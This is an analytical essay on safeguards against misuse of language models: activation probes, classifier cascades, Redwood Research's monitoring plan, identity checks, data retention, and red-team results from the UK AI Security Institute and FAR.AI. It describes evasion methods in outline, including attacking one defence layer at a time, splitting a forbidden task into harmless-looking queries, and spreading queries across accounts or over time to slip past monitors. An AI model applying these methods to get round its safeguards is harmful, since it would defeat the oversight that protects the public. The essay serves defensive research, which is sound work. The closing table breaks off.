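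### Probes on a model's internal activations

Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For the activations $a_t$ at token $t$, it calculates

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

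where $w$ and $b$ come from training and $\sigma$ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The main model has already done the hard work. For a mid-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe to work during a conversation is harder than it looks from the formula, because the training labels apply to whole exchanges and a harmful exchange may begin innocently. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for calling that opening harmless. Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could give the opening a low score with little penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one strange word would not block an answer. Each change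 reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most.

Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, apparently because the probe's judgments were less similar to the classifier's than a second classifier's were. This is relevant to Gleave and McLean's worry that several similar monitors may all fail on the same input. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* makes a stronger claim, that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can more easily change what a model writes than how it represents a request internally. The comparison between probes and classifiers only weakly supports this, because it used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming in which no attacker was trying to fool the probe.

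In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system scores those exchanges by weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The table compares this system with its predecessors. A high-risk vulnerability here means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

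| System | Running cost, relative to the separate classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

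The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier and adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Its refusal rate was measured over a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Red teams spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak.

The table is much better evidence about cost than about robustness. At the separate classifiers' rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The protected models, the questions and the rewards also changed between rounds. The figures do show that Anthropic cut the running cost by more than 95% without any visible loss of protection.

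A red team's failure to find a universal jailbreak is also only limited evidence of robustness. The paid participants found none for the cascade of two exchange classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Closing the known gaps

FAR.AI extends the argument from one company to the whole industry. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness its testers found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already defend against each class. FAR.AI says closing the gaps needs no scientific breakthrough. The models that held up best in its tests came from companies that had worked on layered defences for more than a year, and FAR.AI presents this as a path their competitors could follow.

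The technical report recommends several layers, including probes, filters that use earlier messages as context, and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers. Reasoning is useful to monitor partly because the user's instructions about style don't necessarily apply to it. An attacker may get the model to write its final answer in an unreadable form while its reasoning still describes the task in plain words.

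The claim that existing engineering is enough applies only to attacks like those FAR.AI ran. Its testers assembled prompts in advance and left out methods that repeatedly query the target and use the results to find a weakness. They say these methods can be especially effective against the strongest models, but cost much more. A developer that followed all of FAR.AI's advice would therefore have dealt with the cheaper attacks, but would still need to test how well its system resists these methods.

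Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, now takes a noticeably more hopeful position than the one he took with McLean in 2023. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, describes him as relatively optimistic that careful deployment can contain the worst misuse. It credits the change to monitors that read a model's reasoning, several ways of watching its internal states, and the performance of OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences against weapons requests. He has not concluded that the models are robust. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that researchers consistently get around the safeguards, but that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. They complain that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

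Attacks are much less worthwhile when developers fix jailbreaks quickly. Spending 100 hours on a jailbreak may make sense if it works for a year, but if the developer fixes it within a week, the attacker has to keep finding new ones. Fast repairs don't help against a jailbreak that nobody reports or detects.

### Who pays for the safety margin

Anthropic argues that its safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway, limits the damage from minor jailbreaks. If the margin is wide, a minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests that were unlikely to do harm, and an attacker needs a much stronger one to get answers to dangerous requests.

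Even when a classifier is accurate, most of the requests it blocks are harmless, because attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10 million requests are attacks, and that a classifier blocks 95% of the attacks and 0.05% of everything else. It stops 95 attacks and about 5,000 harmless requests, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

Those 5,000 requests also don't come evenly from all users. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole. The burden became much heavier with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic considers far more dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The system sent them to a less capable model instead of refusing them outright. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most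 locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist who asked "What is protein?" was moved to the weaker model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted refusals as failures.

Programmers are affected too, since Anthropic acknowledges that its cybersecurity classifiers may block some ordinary debugging. Anthropic is harmed when frustrated customers leave, but most of the harm falls on people such as biologists and programmers, who get worse help because their ordinary work resembles something dangerous.

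Anthropic argues that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months, whereas the biology block let it release the model for other uses and narrow the block later. In August 2026, after consulting experts, it rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. The company also checked that it still generally caught harmful requests, though this is a less demanding test than asking people to try to break it.

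Much of the original burden on legitimate users therefore came from crude rules, and better rules could remove it, but some of it will be harder to remove. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, because the same knowledge can serve both medicine and weapons. A scientist developing a live vaccine, for example, has to grow the pathogen it is meant to protect against. A legitimate researcher and an attacker could send the same request, and no classifier could tell them apart from its text alone, so the model's developer would need to know who was asking.

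Later models may not match the 0.05% refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. As a model becomes more capable, more of its knowledge becomes dangerous, and its developer has to choose between blocking more legitimate work and accepting more risk.

### Automated attacks and attacks on one layer at a time

Two results challenge the claim that layered classifiers make attacks expensive. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025) reports defeating a layered set of safeguards one layer at a time, with a 71% success rate. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a fully automated way to develop universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers.

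*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* acknowledges that the 71% figure for the attack on separate layers assumes attackers know which component blocked them. Some services reveal this, but they could conceal it. As a rough illustration, suppose there are three independent layers, and a random attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past each. An attacker who can tell the layers apart, and keep what worked on one while attacking the next, needs about 300 attempts on average, compared with about a million for an attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded.

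Real attackers would do better than this, because they learn from their attempts and some inputs fool several layers. Developers may also find the information hard to hide. If an answer stops halfway, the user can infer that the prompt passed the check before the answer began. A developer could hide this by checking the whole answer before showing any of it, but everyone would then wait longer for replies. Knowing what triggered a block also helps honest users rephrase harmless requests.

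Automation is a more serious problem for this position, because much of what a jailbreak has required is the time of skilled people. The UK institute has jailbroken every model it has tested, but it says some safeguards now take more time, effort and expertise to break. If a program can do the work, an attacker needs less of all three. The attacker would still have to pay to run the program and would risk being noticed while it runs.

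Defenders hope to use that risk. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), the paper behind the institute's announcement, reports that its attack triggers many flags during development, and recommends monitoring batches of requests as well as single conversations. Batch monitoring can strongly favour the defender. If a classifier flags 0.05% of harmless requests at random, a user who sends 1,000 of them will receive half a flag on average, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in a billion. An operator could investigate everyone who reached ten flags and disturb almost no ordinary users.

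But false positives cluster on certain users. When Anthropic was blocking almost all biology questions, a student revising for an exam could have collected ten flags in an evening. A wide safety margin therefore makes each flag weaker evidence that someone is an attacker. The operator can count only the most serious flags, but may then miss a careful attacker. It also has to recognise an attacker who spreads the search across many accounts, which is harder if one person can easily open them.

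## The case that misuse can be contained without robust models

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that developers could probably prevent catastrophic misuse even if their models never became harder to jailbreak than Claude 2 and GPT-4, which were among the leading models at the time. Its plan consists of measures such as making accounts hard to open. If a developer requires a passport for each account with access to its most dangerous model, an attacker it has banned cannot easily return under another name, and one who wants fifty accounts needs fifty passports.

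The argument depends on serious harm taking many requests. A developer that runs its own model sees every request, and it can have people read the suspicious ones, ban the sender and call the police. It can therefore let some dangerous answers through, as long as it catches the user before they have enough to cause serious harm. This reverses the attacker's usual advantage, because the developer has to notice the attacker only once over the whole project.

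### Separate plans for biology and hacking

For biological weapons, Redwood Research considers a small group of people who are not top experts and would get stuck without help. A model could give them the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, and Redwood Research expects this to take at least hundreds of queries.

The developer would first remove biology, especially virology and synthetic biology, from the model's training data, and check that the model really is weak at it. If some customers need a model that knows biology, the developer would train a second version on the missing material and offer it separately, on stricter terms:

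- Users prove their identity, for example with a passport.
- They pay more, perhaps five times the usual price, which covers the cost of monitoring and encourages them to use the ordinary model when it will do.
- A varied set of models checks the traffic. Some might see only the question or only the answer, and others a paraphrase or a copy with random parts missing.
- Experts read the queries that these monitors rate most suspicious, perhaps 1% of the total.
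- The developer permanently bans anyone it catches seeking help with a weapon or trying to jailbreak the model, and reports the would-be weapon makers to the FBI.

The biology model would also have refusal training, but the plan relies much more on monitors, which work best if an attacker cannot tell when they have raised an alarm. The classifiers described earlier, by contrast, stop a suspicious answer immediately, which tells the attacker that the attempt failed. Redwood Research would accept giving attackers some chance to learn by trial and error. For example, the developer might send the most suspicious 2% of queries to a weaker model while people read only the top 0.2%.

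Hacking needs a different plan because thousands of people already do it for a living. Unless models become far better than these people, models will add to the harm mainly by making hacking cheaper. Redwood Research suggests that limiting the damage to $100 million might require keeping cybercrime queries below about 100,000, which implies average damage of $1,000 per query. A developer could miss far more hacking queries than weapons queries.

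But a developer probably cannot remove hacking knowledge from a model that people use to write software. The checks would have to run on its main service, where they must be cheap and where it may be impractical to require identification from every user. Redwood Research proposes running cheap monitors on all traffic, and more expensive ones on a random sample and on whatever the cheap ones flag. People would read perhaps the most suspicious 0.01% of traffic. If banned users keep returning, the developer can still estimate the total damage and start requiring identification once that estimate passes some threshold.

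Random samples are useful for that estimate because an attacker cannot avoid selection by rewording a query. Suppose a service handles a billion queries, and 100,000 of them are for cybercrime. Reviewers who read 100,000 random queries should see about ten of these, which is enough for a rough estimate if the reviewers recognise them as cybercrime.

The figure of $1,000 per query now looks less safe. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, roughly 50 organisations received access to Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and used it to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws so that they could be fixed. A criminal with the same model could look for flaws to exploit. If the average criminal query caused $100,000 of damage, 1,000 queries would be enough to reach $100 million, and the plan for hacking would need to be closer to the one for biology.

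### How much a weak monitor can catch

Suppose a service receives 10 million queries, of which 100 are dangerous, and its monitor flags 0.1% of harmless queries and only 5% of dangerous ones. The monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms and catches about five dangerous queries, so roughly one flag in 2,000 is genuine. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, reviewing them all takes about 830 hours, or a month's work for five people. At $60 an hour, the review costs about half a cent per query.

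A developer could afford this, but reviewers who see 2,000 harmless queries for every dangerous one may stop paying attention. A separate biology model greatly reduces their workload. If it receives only 100,000 of the 10 million queries, the same false-positive rate produces 100 false alarms.

The monitor misses 95% of dangerous queries, but someone planning an attack has to send many. If it catches each dangerous query with probability $d$, and the catches are independent, the chance of flagging a project of $n$ queries at least once is

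$$1 - (1-d)^n$$

| Dangerous queries in the project | Flagged at least once, if $d$ = 5% | Flagged at least once, if $d$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% |
| 300 | over 99.99% | 95% |

Redwood Research uses the example of 100 queries and a 5% catch rate. It acknowledges that a model might instead help by occasionally giving an extremely good answer, in which case between 1 and 30 queries could be dangerous. It doubts that this would help much with a biological weapon, but says the question might be a crux. The number of queries matters because, as the table shows, a monitor that almost always catches a 100-query project misses a five-query one about three times in four.

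A second difficulty is that many people may try to misuse the model. If 200 people each attempted a 100-query project, the chance that at least one would never be flagged is about 70%. Redwood Research therefore proposes that the developer commit in advance to shutting down the biology model, or monitoring it much more closely, once the FBI has more than three open investigations into its users. If the 200 attempts came one after another, the chance that anyone would succeed before the fourth investigation is about 2%, though it would be higher if many people tried at once.

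Review also has to be quick. With a 5% catch rate, there is an even chance of a flag by the 14th query, but an attacker could send all 100 in an afternoon, before anyone has read the flag. Redwood Research suggests suspending users who have many queries waiting for review. A late flag may still help stop a biological weapon, because someone has to make the weapon after getting the advice. It is much less useful if the attacker has already broken into a company and copied its data.

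### When the monitor misses the same thing every time

These calculations assume that each query carries an independent risk of detection, which is untrue for an attacker who has a wording that the monitor never detects.

Suppose half of all attackers have found such a wording and are never flagged, while the monitor catches 10% of the other half's queries. If both groups send equally many queries, the monitor still catches 5% of dangerous queries on average. But it flags only about 44% of 20-query projects instead of 64%, and 50% of 100-query projects instead of 99.4%. The share cannot rise above 50% however long the projects are, because half of the attackers are never flagged. A developer that measured only the average catch rate would not notice this drop in flagged projects.

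Redwood Research answers that attackers cannot practise much against the real monitors, because a failed attempt may get them banned. Its second answer is that the monitors differ from one another, and the system randomly chooses which ones run and which parts of the text they see. A wording that escaped detection once may be caught the next time, so each reuse is a risk.

Both answers help, but attackers could build an imitation of the system from open-weight models and practise on that. Redwood Research would allow this in its proposed test of the plan. Several red teams, each with experts in biology and in language models, would try to get through about 50 varied dangerous queries, knowing the general design but not all the details. The plan passes if they are very likely to be caught. The test measures whether whole projects by people trying to stay hidden are caught, rather than the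 catch rate on a fixed set of queries.

### O'Gara's objections

The essay began as a reply to Aidan O'Gara's *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023), which argued for more research on making models robust. O'Gara liked the essay's plan but pointed out that it still uses automated monitors. If attackers can fool those monitors, the plan will cost more or work less well. Robust models would help any plan except one in which people read everything.

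O'Gara then estimated the cost of having people read every query. If a ChatGPT Plus subscriber, who paid $20 a month, sent ten queries a day and a reviewer spent 15 seconds on each, the reviewing would take an hour and a quarter a month. That would cost $6.25 at a wage of $5 an hour, or $18.75 at $15 an hour. So most companies would want software to discard the harmless queries first. But he noted that attacks on detection systems often succeeded 50% or even 100% of the time, and argued that unreliable software could not save much money without missing more attacks.

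Redwood Research replied that, by the arithmetic above, a monitor that misses 95% of dangerous queries can still be good enough, so a high success rate per attempt does not by itself show that misuse can't be contained. It also suspected that the attackers in those studies could try repeatedly and did not face a varied set of monitors. O'Gara agreed that this was true of the paper he had cited, but said others had done about as well against models with several defences, such as Claude. As far as he knew, Claude's developer did not ban people for attempting misuse, so nobody had tested the effect of bans, which he expected to help a lot.

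He thought Claude 2 could probably already meet the 5% and 0.1% targets. He still worried that defence might get harder, especially for models that accept images, because attacking through images is easier than attacking through text. Redwood Research replied that, at least for biology, some monitors could ignore the images and read only the model's written answer.

By the end, Redwood Research and O'Gara disagreed mainly about how much more robustness the plan would need. Both thought robust monitors would help, but Redwood Research thought existing monitors were likely to be enough and said a realistic red team could prove it wrong. O'Gara suggested a simulation in which a company has to find 100 malicious queries among a trillion, with an identity attached to each query and a limited budget for human review.

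The arithmetic and the simulation both depend on reviewers being able to recognise a dangerous query when they read it. That is doubtful if the attacker has split the task into questions that look harmless.

### Dangerous tasks in harmless pieces

Glukhov and colleagues described this problem in theory, and *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026) measured it. In one of its real examples, people used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as honest applicants also do.

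Brown and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker has a weak model that answers anything and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits a forbidden question into innocent-looking ones, the strong model answers those it does not refuse, and the weak model combines the answers.

To measure what the attacker gains, the researchers needed questions that the weak model could not answer alone and that a well-guarded model would refuse. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge to make them more clearly harmful. From 4,800 candidates, they kept those where several strong models agreed on the answer, Claude refused to respond, and weak models were usually wrong. This left only 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity.

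The table shows the share of the biology questions the attacker answered correctly with at most 12 calls to the strong model per question. For the last column, Brown and colleagues trained the weak model to split questions better, using only harmless examples.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Question split up | Split up by a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
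| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |

Splitting the question helped most against GPT-5, which resisted the jailbreaks best. It answered about 1% of the original questions but 48.3% of the pieces. On harmless questions, which a strong model will answer directly, splitting made the results worse, so the gain came from avoiding refusals, not from the extra computation.

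The results come from only 50 multiple-choice questions, and Brown and colleagues treated agreement between strong models as a sign that an answer was correct. Making a weapon also takes much more than knowing the answers. The results are better evidence that splitting gets past refusals than that it would give someone a dangerous capability.

The pieces of split questions were hard to detect one at a time. Brown and colleagues scored each detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random harmful query as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Llama Guard, a small safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the pieces. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

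The containment argument's 5% catch rate may therefore be too high. In the worst case, the pieces look exactly like ordinary queries and the monitor flags them at the same 0.1% rate. The chance of flagging a 100-query project then falls from 99.4% to about 10%, and a reviewer who opens the flag finds an ordinary biology question.

### Remembering what a user asked before

A stateful defence checks a user's past queries as well as the current one. The simplest version that Brown and colleagues tried checks the user's most recent queries, fewer than 100 of them. It worked well when half of an attacker's queries were harmful. But an attacker can send enough harmless queries between the harmful ones that the earlier harmful ones are no longer recent enough to be checked.

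The improved version keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious queries from the user's whole history. Each time a new query arrives, a model classifies the user as dangerous or not based on this collection. Harmless queries can no longer push out the harmful ones. With the trained Llama Guard as the judge, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, but with Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The defence adds only one model call per query.

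An AUC of 0.86 may be less useful in practice than it sounds, because a service with millions of users can tolerate very few false alarms. If the scores of harmful and harmless users follow two bell curves of equal width, a textbook simplification, a detector with this AUC would catch about 21% of harmful users in a single check at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 6% at a rate of 0.1%. A real service would check each user many times, and newer models would probably do better than Llama-3-70B. But Brown and colleagues found that attackers who mixed in enough harmless queries could drive up the false positives of every detector tested.

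The defence also has to link queries that come from the same person. An attacker with several accounts can send a few pieces from each, so tracking past queries is most useful when combined with identity checks.

### Checking who is asking

Developers can also use identity to decide what a user gets in the first place. The text of a request cannot reliably show who sent it, so *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that a classifier identify only the subject of an answer. The system would then check whether the user has the credentials for that subject.

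Everyday questions would need no credentials. Questions about advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require confirmation from the user's institution, and the system would still refuse clearly harmful requests. This would work well against users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, because the classifier would not have to infer their intent. A question about how antibodies recognise a virus, for example, is still about virology, so a user without credentials would not get an answer.

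The classifier can still be wrong about the subject, and an attacker can try to disguise a virology question as something else. Wybitul suggests building the classifier into the main model by training the model to keep its virology knowledge in a separate component that it has to switch on. Switching on that component would trigger the credential check. Nobody had shown that this works in large language models when Wybitul proposed it.

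Redwood Research's plan has less of this weakness because the ordinary model never learns advanced biology, so it has little to reveal however well the attacker disguises the question. As O'Gara noted, the model might still work out some of that biology from ordinary textbooks.

Anthropic has taken a different approach. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that Claude Fable 5, which the public can use, shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use. The public version therefore still contains the dangerous knowledge, and Anthropic relies on Fable's classifiers and other safeguards to keep it from users. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists two later pairs with the same division between public and restricted access, the most recent from November 2026.

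The versions with restricted access serve people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to vetted organisations through Project Glasswing, which it set up so that defenders could find flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, all of which had to meet its security requirements. OpenAI's Daybreak programme also offers less restricted models to vetted defenders. *Project Glasswing*, a secondary summary of Anthropic's documentation, says that classifiers monitor the partners' activity but do not block it.

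Vetting these users provides much of the protection that would otherwise have to come from a robust model, but it also makes a partner's login very valuable to a thief. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved stolen or misappropriated business credentials. To detect this, the developer has to notice unusual activity on the account, because neither the text of a request nor an identity check made when the account was opened can reveal it.

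Identity checks also exclude people with good reasons to use a model. An independent security researcher may have no institution to vouch for them, and a small laboratory may not know whom to ask for approval. Wybitul acknowledges this unequal access, along with lost privacy and the inconvenience of false positives. Developers may also know less about their existing users than the plan requires. When a US government order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*).

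### Thirty days of stored conversations

A developer can compare new queries with earlier ones only if it stored the earlier ones. Many business customers had agreements under which Anthropic stored none of their prompts or answers. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required these customers to accept 30 days of storage if they wanted its most capable models. Anthropic explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, including espionage campaigns and jailbreaks that try hundreds of small variations on a prompt.

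Under the policy, no employee can read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers may read it in some cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless it is under investigation or the law requires the company to keep it. This time limit protects customers, but it also helps a patient attacker. Someone who spreads 100 queries evenly over ten months never has more than about ten in storage at once, apart from any that Anthropic has already flagged.

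Redwood Research had expected that privacy might be an obstacle and suggested that developers teach customers not to expect it, much as they would not expect emails to a contractor to be private. Customers did not readily accept this. Law firms, banks and drug companies hold information that outsiders may not be allowed to see. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an Anthropic risk report on the company's data-logging policy. Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

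OpenAI did not follow, and in August 2026 its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed a system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and how serious it appears.

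Anthropic then announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts, and automated monitors send warnings to the customer's security team. Anthropic says the system doesn't require review by its own employees. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the public Fable models with no data stored, though classifiers still check each request.

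These arrangements remove the step in which the developer's own experts read a suspicious query and decide whether it is dangerous. A bank has good reason to investigate if a thief is using its login. But warnings that go only to the customer are useless if the customer is the attacker. OpenAI can still act on its warnings, but when most of them are false alarms, a category and a severity score give it little basis for deciding whom to ban. It can ask the customer for the text, but a dishonest company would refuse, and so might an honest one that is forbidden to share it.

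## Are attacks getting harder? What the tests of 2025 and 2026 show

The harder a developer's models are to jailbreak, the less it has to rely on bans and human review. To measure this difficulty, testers may count how many single attempts succeed, or how often an attacker succeeds within a fixed number of attempts. For universal jailbreaks, they may record how many hours an expert needs to find one, or estimate how much money an attacker would have to spend on the search.

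### How the choice of measure changes the result

A model that resists most single attacks can still fail against an attacker who tries repeatedly. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked AI agents built on 22 models in a contest run by the security company Gray Swan. About 62,000 of their 1.8 million attacks (3.4%) succeeded. The organisers then collected some of these attacks into a benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, attacks from the benchmark succeeded 20% to 60% of the time on a single try, depending on the model, and nearly every attack succeeded within ten tries.

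If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 89% of the time. The real figure would be lower if the model resisted every attack on some tasks, because retrying those wouldn't help.

Scores also depend on whether the attacker adapts. VentureBeat warns against comparing a robustness score of 0.963, measured on known attacks, with the 31.5% success rate per attempt that Anthropic published for a browser agent. Anthropic's attacker adapted to the model's behavior across 129 test environments, so the worse figure may reflect a harder test rather than a weaker model. A company that publishes such a figure can look less safe than one that publishes nothing. In its launch materials for Gemini 3, Google claimed stronger resistance to prompt injection without giving a number.

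### Expert hours in the UK institute's tests

The most direct way to test the claim that layered classifiers have made jailbreaks hard to find is to measure how long experts take to find one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. For each model, experts at the institute looked for a universal jailbreak that would get it to answer requests about biological misuse. They broke the older model in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the newer one.

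A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. Two models are weak evidence for such a general claim, and the comparison doesn't name them or say whether the same company made both. Companies differ a great deal. Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, says his team needed about 30 minutes for some of the latest models and about five hours for others, so part of the 40-fold difference could be between companies rather than generations. The 10 minutes is also mostly the time needed to find and apply a known attack, so a developer could have raised the figure considerably by blocking only the known attacks.

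But the figure may understate how much the defences improved. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so the newer model probably faced stronger attacks than the older one. The institute also expects a novice to need far longer than its experts.

Davies calls expert time a rough metric, and automation makes it harder to interpret. If testers start using tools like the institute's automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers, the hours they report will fall even if the defences have not changed, and they will also need to report computing costs.

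Protection is also very uneven within a single model. Davies says his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. According to the UK AI Security Institute, such gaps arise because developers often build a monitor for only one kind of misuse, and because subjects with few harmless uses are easier to block. The institute also found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, even within a well-defended subject.

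This helps explain why public reports about jailbreaks seem to contradict one another. A developer can truthfully report that its biology safeguards withstood hours of attacks on the same day that a user posts a screenshot of the model producing something vile. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their safeguards, and only weakly to how capable their models are.

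### Cybersecurity jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In 2026, the institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious query OpenAI supplied for the test, including in tasks where the model acts as an agent over many turns.

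OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes new classifiers that work much like Anthropic's probes and pause a suspicious answer while a second check decides whether to block it. OpenAI says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and that this will inconvenience some honest users. It also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, counted in A100 chips, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

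OpenAI concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and says it aims to make them slow and difficult to find. According to the security vendor Penligent's account of the system card, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and did not seem to lower the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them before release, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

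The institute's jailbreaks did not have to be rebuilt at each turn, which is a problem for OpenAI's account of the risk. The company worries less about jailbreaks that work on a single request, because serious hacking takes dozens or hundreds of turns and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one will soon find it too much work.

OpenAI's tests of its monitors also suggest that its defences are weaker in cybersecurity than in biology. On sets of deliberately difficult examples, the monitors caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases, but the two sets may not be equally hard.

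The GPT-5.5 cybersecurity jailbreak took six hours, and a biology jailbreak took seven in 2025. This doesn't show that progress has stopped, because cybersecurity was not the best-defended subject in 2025, and the institute could break at least one model outside biology in about 10 minutes. If cybersecurity jailbreaks were that easy then, six hours would be a large improvement. Settling the question would require results from the same test on an older and a newer model, which the institute has not published.

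OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 99.5% for Sol and 59% for Astra, so the improvement is much less impressive against someone who can keep trying. These figures cover only the model's own refusals, and an attacker would also have to get past the classifiers. OpenAI also makes the model more cautious for accounts it considers risky, so later attempts may be harder than earlier ones.

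OpenAI says Astra is also more robust over longer tasks, where the institute's jailbreaks of Sol worked best. The company bases this claim on its own offline tests and on jailbreak testing by its staff and outsiders. OpenAI chose the test requests behind the 91.5% figure and checks new models against jailbreaks it already knows about, so an attacker with a new method may do better than the figure suggests.

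### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The institute tests one model at a time, usually in cooperation with its developer. In July 2026, FAR.AI published a comparison that used the same attacks on four leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* describes a collection of 67 building blocks for attacks, taken mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can contain a forbidden request on their own, for example inside a fictional scenario. The rest are additions, such as a false claim of authority, an encoding or a fixed follow-up message.

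The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI's program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500. FAR.AI tried them on requests in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

The testers began with eight requests in each field because running every combination on every request would have cost too much. Combinations that succeeded on at least half of these moved on to 24 new requests, and those that succeeded on half of the new requests moved on to the full set of 72. FAR.AI applied its 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak to the results on the full set.

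| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
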